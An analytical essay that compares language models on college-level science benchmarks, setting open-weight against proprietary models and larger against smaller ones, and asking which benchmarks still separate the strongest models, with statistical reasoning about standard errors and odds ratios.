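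The narrow gap on MMLU-Pro partly reflects how close together all the scores are. In a NIST evaluation of models that included GPT-5 and the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking, seven models scored between 85.5% and 90.2% on MMLU-Pro and between 71.2% and 86.9% on GPQA. SuperGPQA scores are much further from the ceiling, so its small gap is more informative about the models. With 26,500 questions, a lead of 3.4 points is about eight standard errors, so the difference is real but small. Qwen3-235B also beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 (60.1%) on SuperGPQA.

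The gap between GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B is much larger on NaturalReasoning, which has no answer options, than on MMLU-Pro. Guessing explains little of this difference. If both models guessed blindly among ten options whenever they didn't know an answer, their 5.1-point gap on MMLU-Pro would correspond to a gap of about 5.7 points in the share of answers they knew. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark the NaturalReasoning answers, and it might have favoured the style of GPT-5, another OpenAI model. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also beat Qwen3-235B on NaturalReasoning, by 7.9 and 6.9 points.

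On CFE-Bench, the gap at the top depends heavily on one or two models. Gao and colleagues tested 16 open-weight and 10 proprietary models on the text problems. The proprietary model scored higher in 143 of the 160 possible pairs of one proprietary and one open-weight model (89%), so the groups differ but overlap. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-397B beat five proprietary models, including Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 42.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its lead over Opus 4.5 is only about 1.6 standard errors, but its 19-point lead over Sonnet 4.5 is far too large to be chance.

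Excluding Google's three Gemini models, the best proprietary score on the text problems is 52.8%, from Claude Opus 4.6. That puts it 13 problems ahead of Qwen3.5-397B, a difference of about one standard error. The 16.4-point gap in the table is therefore Google's lead over all other developers, including proprietary ones.

The gap on the figure problems depends even more on a single model. Qwen3.5-397B solved 65 of the 144 problems, against 70 for the Gemini models, but no other open-weight model scored above 10.4%. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February 2026, the same month Gao and colleagues published their results. If it had come out a few weeks later, they would have reported a gap of 38 percentage points instead of 3.5.

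### Kimi K3 on the corrected physics questions

In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which at 2.8 trillion parameters was by far the largest open-weight model at the time. Moonshot published its results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, called the scores exceptionally strong but suspected "benchmaxxing", meaning that Moonshot had tuned the model to these benchmarks in a way that somewhat reduced its general ability. Neither is a neutral source, since Moonshot chose which results to publish and Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes two of the three rival models.

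Ansari and colleagues independently tested Kimi K3 and two smaller open-weight models on the three physics sets written by specialists. The table shows average accuracy over four attempts after correction, in per cent.

| Model | Access | Tools | HLE-Physics | CMT-Benchmark | CritPt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proprietary | Yes | 78.7 | 87.2 | 87.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Proprietary | Yes | 75.7 | 85.2 | 78.2 |
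| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | Yes, with web search | 72.8 | 84.2 | 66.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Proprietary | No | 64.9 | 78.1 | 54.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Open-weight | Yes, with web search | 51.1 | 60.7 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Open-weight | No | 38.8 | 54.6 | 28.2 |

The six models rank in the same order on all three sets, with Kimi K3 third, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kimi K3 leads Gemini by about 8 points on HLE-Physics, but with 116 questions that is only a little more than one standard error. Kimi K3 also ran inside OpenAI's coding agent and could search the web, while Gemini had no tools. Its searches might have turned up discussions of the questions, since the text of Humanity's Last Exam is public. The results show only that an open-weight model with tools can match a strong proprietary model without them.

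Before the corrections, Kimi K3 looked as good as the best models on two of the three sets. It averaged 47.0% on HLE-Physics, the same as Claude Fable 5 and a fraction of a point below GPT-5.6 Sol, and it had the highest score on CMT-Benchmark, 61.5%. On CritPt it scored 23.4%, against 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. After the corrections, it was 5.8 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on HLE-Physics and 3.1 points behind on CMT-Benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead on HLE-Physics is not entirely reliable, because the audit removed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. Its lead on CMT-Benchmark amounts to one or two questions out of 49.

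If Moonshot had tuned Kimi K3 on the faulty answer keys, the model's uncorrected score should be unusually high relative to its corrected score. On HLE-Physics, its uncorrected score was 65% of its corrected score, compared with 60% to 63% for the three proprietary models. That difference is too small to support Clark's suspicion, though this comparison would not detect tuning on questions with correct answer keys.

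Whether the open-weight GLM-5.3-Flash ranks above or below the proprietary Gemini 3.1 Pro on HLE-Physics depends on the measure. Its average accuracy is 14 points lower than Gemini's, but its pass@4 is higher, since it solved 91 of the 116 questions in at least one of four attempts and Gemini solved 86. GLM-5.3-Flash could often reach the right answer, but not reliably.

Ansari and colleagues did not run the open-weight models on UGPhysics, PHYBench or PRISM-Physics, because the leading models had nearly reached the ceiling there. The audit therefore doesn't show whether a gap between open-weight and proprietary models remains on ordinary undergraduate problems.

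### Truss problems and the models of autumn 2026

The truss benchmark uses ordinary undergraduate problems. Apostolakis and colleagues published results at the end of October 2026 for thirteen models, including newer proprietary ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. The three open-weight models scored between 65.0% and 74.0%, and the ten proprietary models scored between 64.5% and 97.0%. Six of the proprietary models scored above 90%, but GPT-5.6 Luna (64.5%) and Claude Sonnet 5 (71.5%) scored about the same as the open-weight models.

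The 23-point gap at the top, the largest in the comparison table, is partly a result of which open-weight models the team could use. Every problem has a drawing, so a model had to accept images. It also had to return answers in a fixed, machine-readable format and be available through a public service within the team's budget. Apostolakis and colleagues note that these conditions ruled out many capable open-weight models in particular. Kimi K3 was not tested. The Yale audit includes Kimi K3 but not GPT-6 Astra, so the two studies together don't show how far the strongest open-weight model of that summer was behind the strongest proprietary model of that autumn.

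The test settings seem to have favoured the open-weight models, so they can't explain the gap. GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ran at high reasoning effort, with output limits of 64,000 and 60,000 tokens per answer. The four OpenAI models ran at medium effort with a limit of 20,000.

The groups differed more when a student insisted that correct work was wrong. The proprietary models rejected the correct solution in 12.4% of the problems they had solved themselves, and the open-weight models did so in 34.6%. The groups overlap here too, since the open-weight MiniMax-M3 rejected it in 20.0% of cases and the proprietary Gemini 3.1 Pro in 25.5%. When the student's work contained a planted error and the student only asked whether it was right, every model found the error at least 90% of the time, so the groups could differ by at most 10 percentage points.

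### Does the gap grow with difficulty?

Guo and colleagues report that the gap between proprietary and open-weight models on SciVQR widens as the questions get harder. They sorted the questions into easy, medium and hard by source, such as high-school exams or graduate textbooks. Xiaomi's MiMo-VL-7B was the best open-weight model at every level.

| Level | Best proprietary score | MiMo-VL-7B | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
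|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 89.4% | 79.7% | 9.7 | 2.1 |
| Medium | 82.0% | 69.7% | 12.3 | 2.0 |
| Hard | 72.0% | 55.4% | 16.6 | 2.1 |

The gap in points grows as the questions get harder, but judging by the last column, the difference in ability seems to stay about the same. The odds of a correct answer are the number of right answers for each wrong one, or p/(1 − p) for a model with accuracy p. On easy questions, the best proprietary model has odds of 0.894/0.106, or about 8.4, and MiMo-VL-7B has 0.797/0.203, or about 3.9. On hard questions, the odds fall to about 2.6 and 1.2. The proprietary model's odds are about twice as high at every difficulty level.

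In the simplest version of item response theory, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability σ(θ − b), so its odds of success are e^(θ − b). Dividing one model's odds by another's cancels b and leaves e raised to the difference in ability. A constant odds ratio therefore means a constant difference in ability, even though the gap in points is smaller on easy questions, where both scores are close to the ceiling. Guessing among the answer options complicates this a little by raising both models' odds. Still, harder questions on SciVQR seem to make the difference in ability easier to see without making it larger.

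In Guo and colleagues' own results, the open-weight MiMo-VL-7B beat the proprietary GPT-4o by 10.3 points on easy questions, 16.2 on medium ones and 10.6 on hard ones. This contradicts their claim that open-weight models trail proprietary ones at every difficulty level.

The corrected physics sets may show a gap that really grows. GPT-5.6 Sol's odds of a correct answer were about 1.4 times Kimi K3's on HLE-Physics and 1.3 times on CMT-Benchmark, but 3.5 times on CritPt, whose problems come from current research. Part of the increase may be due to GPT-5.6 Sol's Max reasoning effort on CritPt. CritPt is also far above college level, so a growing gap there would be weak evidence about how the models compare on textbook problems.

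### What else differs between the groups

Publishing a model's parameters doesn't make it worse at chemistry. If open-weight models score lower, the cause must be some other difference that tends to accompany open weights, and evaluators rarely control for such differences.

CFE-Bench includes two closely matched models from Alibaba. Anyone can download Qwen3.5-397B, while Qwen3.5-plus runs only on Alibaba's own service. The open-weight model solved 213 of the 449 problems and the proprietary one solved 211. The two models may be nearly identical internally, and if so, the pair shows only that access by itself makes no difference. The result also suggests that whether a model is proprietary is a poor predictor of its score when the developer and generation are the same.

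Training for reasoning explains much of the gap between proprietary and open-weight models on SciVQR. Three of the four proprietary models tested are reasoning models, but only two of the eleven open-weight models are. Among models without such training, the best open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 61.8% and the proprietary GPT-4o scored 60.7%. The gap appears only among reasoning models, where the best proprietary score was 79.3% and MiMo-VL-7B scored 69.2%. That comparison is also uneven, because MiMo-VL-7B is small, with 7 billion parameters.

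CFE-Bench's 16,000-token limit on reasoning could also have affected the groups differently, but Gao and colleagues don't report how often each model reached it.

Both kinds of model are improving quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best proprietary ones on that index by an average of four months and 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and about 7 points. Because this lag is short, the gap in any one study depends on which models of each kind had been released just before the tests. A new open-weight model can beat a year-old proprietary one even if the best proprietary model is always ahead.

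The lag also depends on whether the questions are public. According to *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the discussion site LessWrong, open-weight models are 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. This difference is consistent with open-weight developers training or tuning their models more heavily on public problems. But the private benchmarks may also test different abilities, and with eight private and nine public benchmarks, a few unusual ones could account for much of the difference. The open-weight models' lower scores on the new truss problems also suggest a larger lag on questions that weren't already public, but this evidence is weak too.

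Most college-level science benchmarks are public. If open-weight models gain more from public problems than proprietary models do, their scores on SciBench's textbook set would now make them look closer to proprietary models than they are.

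## Do they separate larger models from smaller ones of the same family?

Wang and colleagues also claim that SciBench separates models by size, reporting "a clear correlation" between parameter count and score in both the LLaMA and GPT series. This claim can be tested only for LLaMA, because OpenAI has not published the sizes of the GPT models in the study. Without tools, GPT-4-Turbo scores higher than GPT-4, but when both are prompted to use Python, it scores lower. Size can't explain both results, because a model's size doesn't change with the prompt.

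The table shows how many of the 583 textbook problems each LLaMA-2 model solved.

| Setting | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-2-70B | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, no examples | 6 | 14 | 1.8 |
| Chain-of-thought, no examples | 4 | 11 | 1.8 |
| Chain-of-thought, with examples | 21 | 49 | 3.5 |
| Python, with examples | 7 | 30 | 3.9 |

Without examples, both models score so low that the gap could be chance. A paired test might be more decisive, but it requires results for each problem. If the larger model solved the same six problems as the smaller one and eight more, the gap with the plain prompt would be 2.8 standard errors.

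With examples, the gap is too large to be due to chance, but it is uneven across textbooks. With chain-of-thought prompting, 12 of the 28 extra problems that the larger model solved come from one physical chemistry textbook. Neither model solved any of the 164 problems from the classical dynamics, thermodynamics and differential equations books, so more than a quarter of the test contributed nothing to the comparison.

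The larger model also did better on the closed exams. With the plain prompt, LLaMA-2-70B earned 96 of the 591 available points and LLaMA-2-7B earned 55. But the smaller model scored one point higher on the data mining midterm, where most questions are multiple-choice or true-false and guessing helps.

SciBench separated these two models once they had examples to follow. But this is only one pair, and with two models a "correlation" means only that the larger one scored higher. Across families, size was a poor guide. With the plain prompt, Mistral-7B solved 34 problems and LLaMA-2-70B, which is ten times its size, solved 14, a gap of about three standard errors. With chain-of-thought prompting and examples, LLaMA-2-70B led 49 to 36.

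### Three sizes on MIT course problems

Google researchers published better evidence on size a year before SciBench. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) introduced OCWCourses, a set of 272 undergraduate problems from MIT's public course materials, on subjects such as solid-state chemistry and special relativity. Every problem has a number or a formula as its answer, and they used SymPy to mark the models' answers.

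The Minerva paper tested PaLM, a general language model, at three sizes, and Minerva, which is PaLM with further training on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. In another test, Minerva wrote 64 solutions to each problem and submitted the most common answer. This majority vote helps because correct solutions reach the same answer, while wrong ones tend to reach different answers.

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one attempt | Minerva, vote of 64 |
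|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 7.7% | 12.5% |
| 62 billion | 5.9% | 12.9% | 23.5% |
| 540 billion | 7.1% | 17.6% | 30.8% |

Scores rise with model size in every column, but with 272 problems the individual steps are hard to tell from chance. In the middle column, the increase from 8 to 62 billion parameters is about two standard errors, and the increase from 62 to 540 billion is about one and a half. Only the increase from 8 to 540 billion, at 3.5 standard errors, is clear.

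The 540-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat the 62-billion-parameter version by 23.5 points on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and by 19.6 on the science and mathematics questions in MMLU. On OCWCourses the gap was only 1.2 points, well under one standard error, because the university problems were too hard for both models.

The table also shows two ways a smaller model can beat a larger one. The first is training on the right material, which let Minerva with 8 billion parameters do slightly better than PaLM with 540 billion. The second is spending more computation on each answer. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva, voting over 64 attempts, beat a single attempt by the 540-billion-parameter Minerva by 6 points.

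The effect of size in Minerva may be larger than it looks, because Google trained the largest version on only 26 billion tokens of the additional material, compared with 164 billion for the smallest. The team describes the largest version as highly undertrained.

### Open-weight families since 2025

Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS are open-weight model families with published sizes, so they allow a cleaner comparison. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested both families on two large multiple-choice sets, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, and on the free-form questions of NaturalReasoning.

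| Model | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | NaturalReasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.3% | 51.8% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.6% | 56.2% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.9% | 56.5% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 82.3% | 63.1% | 70.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.4% | 48.9% | 67.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.3% | 55.3% | 65.0% |

Qwen3 scores rise with each increase in model size, and the sets are so large that sampling error is well under a point. The smallest Qwen3 model in the study, with 4 billion parameters, fits the pattern with 48.5% on a sample of SuperGPQA. The larger GPT-OSS model also scores higher than the smaller one on the two multiple-choice sets, but the smaller model leads by 2.3 points on NaturalReasoning.

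Another reason to put little trust in gaps of a few points here is that the study gives Qwen3-14B's SuperGPQA score as 56.2%, 54.5% and 50.5% in different places. Differences of that size between runs or settings could reorder neighbouring models, but they could not easily account for the 11-point gap between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-235B.

Added size also seems to help less than it used to. LLaMA-2-70B has ten times the parameters of LLaMA-2-7B and, with chain-of-thought prompting and examples, had about 2.5 times its odds of a correct answer. Qwen3-235B has 29 times the parameters of Qwen3-8B but only about 1.7 times its odds on MMLU-Pro and 1.6 times on SuperGPQA. The comparison is rough because the problem sets differ and guessing narrows the Qwen3 gaps a little.

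A model's size can now mean either its total number of parameters or the number it uses for each token. Mixture-of-experts models, such as Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. Qwen3-235B uses about 22 billion of its parameters at a time, and Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 76.9% on MMLU-Pro and 57.4% on SuperGPQA, about the same as Qwen3-32B, which uses all of its parameters for every token. In this comparison, the total number of parameters predicts the score better than the number in use, but one pair of models is not enough to establish a pattern.

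Storing a model's parameters at lower precision, in 4 bits each instead of 16, cuts its memory to a quarter but lowers its accuracy somewhat. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B scored 49.0% on SuperGPQA at 4 bits, against 48.5% for Qwen3-4B at 16 bits, and concluded that size matters more than precision. With 10,000 questions, that half-point difference is less than one standard error. The two models also take up about the same memory, 7 and 8 gigabytes, so the result is a tie for someone choosing a model to fit a particular computer.

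Accuracy also increased with model size on *Sci-Rho* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of science problems with images, within every family except one, where InternVL3.5-14B did not follow the trend.

### Parameter count across 4,395 models

Kearns has the most data on size, covering 4,395 open-weight models that range from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. For each of his 19 tests, he fitted an item response curve that predicts a model's score from only the logarithm of its parameter count, which he used in place of ability.

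The curve accounted for 12% to 52% of the variation in scores between models, depending on the test. Kearns also fitted the curves to the lowest-scoring 80% of models on each test and used them to predict the scores of the top 20%. On all 19 tests, size predicted these scores less accurately than the models' results on the other tests did, and the average squared error from size alone was about three times that of his best method.

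These figures combine all families, and many of the models are variants of one another with the same size but different training. Size should explain more within a single family. The tests were also multiple-choice, and the leaderboard that supplied the data scored the letter to which each model assigned the highest probability. The models did not write out their reasoning, which is one of the main ways a small model can narrow the gap with a larger one.

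### Price tiers of unknown size

For proprietary models, comparing tiers is the closest substitute for comparing sizes. Developers usually sell a family as a capable, expensive model and one or more cheaper, faster ones. The cheaper models are probably smaller, but they may also differ in training or in how long they reason.

| Benchmark | Higher tier | Lower tier | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
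| CFE-Bench, text problems | Claude Opus 4.5, 42.0% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% | 12.5 |
| CFE-Bench, text problems | Gemini 3 Pro, 58.0% | Gemini 3 Flash, 58.7% | −0.7 |
| TrussTutor-Bench | GPT-5.6 Sol, 95.5% | GPT-5.6 Luna, 64.5% | 31.0 |
| TrussTutor-Bench | Claude Opus 5, 91.5% | Claude Sonnet 5, 71.5% | 20.0 |

Three of the four gaps are larger than three standard errors. The exception is Google's pair on CFE-Bench, from Gao and colleagues. Gemini 3 Flash solved two more text problems than Gemini 3 Pro, and both solved 70 of the 144 problems with figures. Anthropic's pair differed by 12 points on the problems with figures too. CFE-Bench can evidently separate larger models from smaller ones, so the tie suggests that Google's two models were about equally good at these problems.

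In the truss tests by Apostolakis and colleagues, the two models in each pair ran with the same reasoning effort and output limit, so these settings don't explain the gaps. But every problem came with a drawing, so a cheaper model that reads drawings badly could fail a problem it would solve from a full description.

Higher-tier models do not always outscore lower-tier models from a different generation. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 93.0%, one point above the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic's most capable line, scored 86.0%, 5.5 points below Opus 5, although Fable ran at high effort and Opus at medium. When Fable was wrong, it had usually stopped reasoning long before its limit and given a complete answer. Apostolakis and colleagues suggest that it may have spent too little thought on problems it treated as routine.

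The gap between larger and smaller models also depends on the task. When a student disputed correct work, Sol confirmed it only 2 points more often than Luna. The gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 fell from 20 points to 10.5.

### Why a small model can catch up

Size matters less when a smaller model has had better training. In the study by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, handled 48.7% of a mix of chat and reasoning queries on a personal computer, while Mixtral-8x7B, from 2023 and with about six times as many parameters, handled 23.2%. Because the mix includes chat, these figures don't measure science ability, but they show how quickly newer models can overcome a size disadvantage.

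Training a model to reason at length has a similar effect. On CFE-Bench, the ordinary version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 solved 19.0% of the text problems, while the reasoning version, which is the same size, solved 39.0%. That 20-point gain is larger than the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model, scored 34.4%, well ahead of the ordinary Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Guo and colleagues found that a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters beat an ordinary one with 72 billion on SciVQR.

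Reasoning versions don't always score much higher than ordinary ones. Of the 305 text problems, Qwen3-235B solved 99 in its ordinary version and 100 in its reasoning version, and DeepSeek V3.2 went from 127 to 132. The 16,000-token cap on reasoning may have lowered some models' scores more than others'.

Reasoning helps a small model because it can find and repair its own mistakes. On an eleven-step solution, the typical length in CFE-Bench, a small model that gets 85% of steps right finishes about 17% of the time, and a larger one at 94% about half the time. Now suppose the small model checks each step, notices two thirds of its errors and redoes those steps once. Its success rate per step becomes

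0.85 + 0.15 × (2/3) × 0.85 = 0.935

and 0.935¹¹ is about 48%, nearly level with the larger model.

The larger model can also learn to check its work. When it does, it gets 97.8% of steps right and finishes about 78% of the problems, still 30 points ahead of the smaller model. This is why a small reasoning model can beat a large ordinary one while GPT-5.6 Luna still trails GPT-5.6 Sol by 31 points. Training to reason makes size matter less mainly when only the smaller model has had it, or when the problems are easy enough that both models score near the maximum.

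Developers can also train a small model on text written by a larger one, a method called distillation. This text can include worked solutions and well-chosen exercises that would be expensive to get from people. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, training on synthetic problems from a stronger model raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on a private physics set by 5.7 points. The gain is modest, and the experiment didn't measure how much it narrowed the accuracy gap with the stronger model.

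### Problems that still favour size

A model can fix an algebra slip by checking its solution, but if it never learned Planck's law, checking won't supply it. Models store what they know in their parameters, so larger models should keep their advantage longest on problems that depend on recalling many specific facts.

Some evidence fits the idea that size helps most with recall. Among Kearns's tests, size best explained scores on one that asks which small change turns the name of a film or musician into a joke, which requires recognising the name. It explained scores least well on a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth, which needs almost no outside knowledge. In *Sci-Rho*, the best model with 4 billion parameters scored 23.9% in biology and 54% to 72% in the other subjects. The model that led the 8-to-14-billion group in almost every subject scored 51.7% in biology and 68% to 83%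 elsewhere. The gap between the two is much larger in biology, arguably the subject that relies most on recall, although the models come from different families. When Zhou and colleagues added the relevant formulas to engineering problems, the small Qwen2.5-7B gained 16.6 points.

It is less clear whether hard problems in general favour larger models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues sorted their questions into difficulty levels based on the size of the smallest model that could solve each one. Larger models do better on the harder levels by construction, so those results can't show whether difficulty favours size. A fair test would grade difficulty independently of the models, for example by how many students solve each problem, and compare models of one family that have had the same training.

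## Which of these benchmarks still separate the strongest models?

The strongest models of late 2026 solve nearly all ordinary college problems, so most benchmarks built from such problems can no longer rank them. GPQA shows how fast this happened. PhD-level experts wrote its graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions to be "Google-proof", so that a web search would not easily turn up the answers.

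When GPQA came out in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 39% on it, against an expert baseline of 70%, according to *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Two years later GPT-5.2 scored 92%. Each question has four options, so a model that guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer would get these scores by knowing 19% and 89% of the answers. The expert baseline doesn't show how many of the experts' misses were their own mistakes and how many came from faulty questions.

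Top scores have changed little since. A 2026 newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko lists a GPQA score of 93.6%, apparently for GPT-5.5, which put it third of 54 models. If this score and GPT-5.2's are both from the 198-question GPQA Diamond, GPT-5.5 leads by three questions. That is fewer than the six Diamond questions that Land and Bikel's method flagged as possibly having a wrong answer key.

### Textbook exercises and SciBench itself

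In 2025, a small model already scored close to the maximum on first-year physics problems. Bralin and Rebello (2025), in *AI Reasoning Models for Problem Solving in Physics*, tested OpenAI's o3-mini on 408 problems from Halliday and Resnick's *Fundamentals of Physics*, a textbook that also supplied problems for SciBench. They used odd-numbered problems, which have answers in the book, and excluded any with a figure or table. The model attempted each problem five times, and a person checked its answers against the book's.

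A problem counted as solved only if the model answered it correctly on all five attempts. o3-mini solved 384 of the 408 problems, or 94%. Its accuracy on a single attempt was therefore between 94% and 99%, depending on how many attempts failed on the other 24 problems. Sixteen of those 24 came from the last six chapters, which cover oscillations, waves and heat.

Some of the failures were arithmetic errors. In a problem about two neutron stars falling towards each other, o3-mini gave the square root of 3.335 × 10¹⁴ as 5.78 × 10⁵, when it is 1.826 × 10⁷. Others may have been caused by ambiguous problems in the book. One problem gives a gas's starting pressure as a gauge pressure (measured relative to the atmosphere) but doesn't specify whether the final pressure is gauge or absolute. o3-mini treated the final pressure as absolute in four attempts, which gave the book's answer, and as gauge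 in the fifth.

Because the book is so widely used, o3-mini's training data may include solutions to these problems. Either way, a stronger model could solve at most 24 more of them than o3-mini did, and fewer if some of the reference answers are wrong.

This study is probably the best guide to how leading models would score on SciBench today, because it seems that nobody publishes those scores any more. Recent papers mention the benchmark only for comparison. For example, *PhysElite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists it without a score and classes it as school-level, although its problems come from university textbooks.

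### What Artificial Analysis retired

Artificial Analysis now lists GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, SciCode and the original versions of Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt as legacy evaluations. Version 5.0 of its overall index combines nine tests, none of which is a set of textbook or exam problems. Science makes up a quarter of the index. Most of that comes from Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands on a computer, and the rest comes from 40 hard challenges among the 70 in a second version of CritPt. A 1,000-question subset called HLE-Diamond replaces the full Humanity's Last Exam.

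Not every retired benchmark was saturated. The highest score that Artificial Analysis reports on the original Humanity's Last Exam is 55.5%, by Claude Fable 5. But the corrections by Zhai and colleagues suggest that about a quarter of the questions have defects that cause correct answers to be marked wrong. If so, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 75%, and 55.5% is nearly three quarters of that.

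The smaller sets are harder but less precise. If two models each solve about half of the problems, a gap of 4.5 points between them equals two standard errors on 1,000 questions. On 40 challenges, the gap has to be about 22 points, although a paired test could detect a smaller one. If the 40 challenges were classed as hard because of past failures, the subset may also contain a higher proportion of faulty ones.

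### Do the newer exam sets still have room?

The doctoral exam set of Feng, Zhao and colleagues was nearly saturated when its corrected version came out in 2026. On its 602 test problems without figures, GPT-6 Astra scored 90.4%, GPT-6 Sol 90.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 89.9%. The open-weight Qwen3.8-27B was next with 88.5%, about one standard error behind Astra. Universities typically pass students on these exams at 40% to 70%, and they usually give partial credit, which this benchmark does not.

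The set still separates weaker models from stronger ones. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model in the same family, scored 82.7%, almost four standard errors below Astra. Most of the 49 open-weight models solved fewer than half of the problems.

Three of its models also took the corrected HLE-Physics test in the Yale audit, and there the scores are far apart.

| Model | Doctoral exam problems | HLE-Physics, corrected |
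|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.9% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.5% | 38.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 85.5% | 51.1% |

The ceiling explains only part of this. GPT-5.6 Sol's odds of a correct answer are about 1.2 times Qwen's on the exam problems and 5.8 times on HLE-Physics, but the two ratios would be equal under the simplest item response model. Tools account for some of the difference, since Qwen had none on HLE-Physics and the other two models did. Qwen may also have trained on the exam problems, which come from public sources. And HLE-Physics may require knowledge that a 27-billion-parameter model lacks.

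CFE-Bench, from Gao and colleagues, appears to leave models much more room to improve. In February 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro led it with 59.7%, and the best model from another developer, GPT-5.2, scored 48.8%. That gap is more than three standard errors, so CFE-Bench separated the leading models of the time. Nobody appears to have published scores for newer models or an independent audit of the answers.

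Much of the apparent room for improvement on CFE-Bench may come from its 16,000-token cap on reasoning. Feng, Zhao and colleagues allowed reasoning models about 65,000 tokens of output, and Qwen3.5-122B solved 80.9% of their doctoral exam problems. The larger Qwen3.5-397B solved only 48.5% of CFE-Bench's text problems under the cap. CFE-Bench's problems may also be harder, but they are homework problems, and it would be surprising if they were that much harder than doctoral exams.

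Wrong reference answers could also be holding the scores down. GPT-6 Astra would have scored about 84% instead of 90% if Feng, Zhao and colleagues had not removed 75 faulty problems in their final review. Human experts checked CFE-Bench carefully, but human checkers had missed many errors in the doctoral exam set.

### New problems from experts

Benchmark developers can replace published problems with new ones written by experts. For FrontierScience, OpenAI recruited 42 former medallists and national coaches from the science olympiads to write olympiad-style questions with short answers, and 45 scientists to write research tasks that should take a scientist at least three to five hours. From more than 700 questions, OpenAI released 100 olympiad questions and 60 research tasks, and kept the rest private to check later for contamination.

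The research tasks have no single answer to check against, so GPT-5 grades each response on a list of criteria worth ten points in total. On one task, about a family of dyes called phthalocyanines, a response earns a full point for explaining why the usual one-step synthesis allows little control over part of the molecule, and half a point for mentioning the method's limits without that explanation. A response counts as a success if it earns at least seven points, so a model that reliably earns six and a half scores close to zero, while one that reliably earns seven scores 100%.

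On the olympiad questions, GPT-5.2 scored 77% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76%. On the research tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 25%, the same as the older GPT-5. So in January 2026 the research tasks were far from saturated but didn't separate two generations of OpenAI's models. Reasoning effort made more difference than the choice of model on the olympiad questions, where raising it took GPT-5.2 from 67.5% to 77.1%.

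These questions avoid the contamination of old exams, but their scores are harder to interpret. Every research score depends on the judgement of an OpenAI model, which acts as the grader. Wang, Lin and colleagues also discarded or rewrote questions that OpenAI's internal models answered well, so they expect the set to be biased against those models. They did not test any people, so we don't know what a good chemist would score.

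A low score doesn't always mean that a benchmark is hard. PhysElite has 11,586 olympiad-level physics problems from the practice materials of prize-winning secondary-school students. The best model, Grok-4.2, answered 33.7% correctly, while a group of prize-winning students answered 48.5% correctly. GPT-5.2 scored 24.0%, a third of its score on FrontierScience's olympiad questions. The older and smaller o3-mini scored 26.2%, even though only GPT-5.2 was given the diagrams.

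That ordering suggests something besides physics ability affects the scores, perhaps the models' settings or the reference answers. Xu and colleagues note that the students' familiarity with this type of problem can affect their results. Models do far better on real olympiad exams. *ScienceArena* (2026) used the official marking schemes of thirteen recent competitions, and the top models earned medal-equivalent scores on several of the international exams. Chemistry was among the weak subjects.

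### Research calculations

In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* reported that models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 failed to solve most of its research-level problems. Twenty months later, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave five models 50 unpublished research calculations, and GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them.

Physicists from many specialities supplied the problems. They often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough that the old answer would not help. For example, one problem adapts a published result about black holes in five-dimensional space-time to four dimensions. A co-author of the original paper took about a day to redo the calculation. Another problem is to find the width of the structures that form in a fluid as it flows over a flat plate, which requires simulating the flow. The team asked for numerical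 answers wherever it could, so that graders would not have to compare formulas.

Each model could run programs, and each took the test once with web search and once without.

| Model | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
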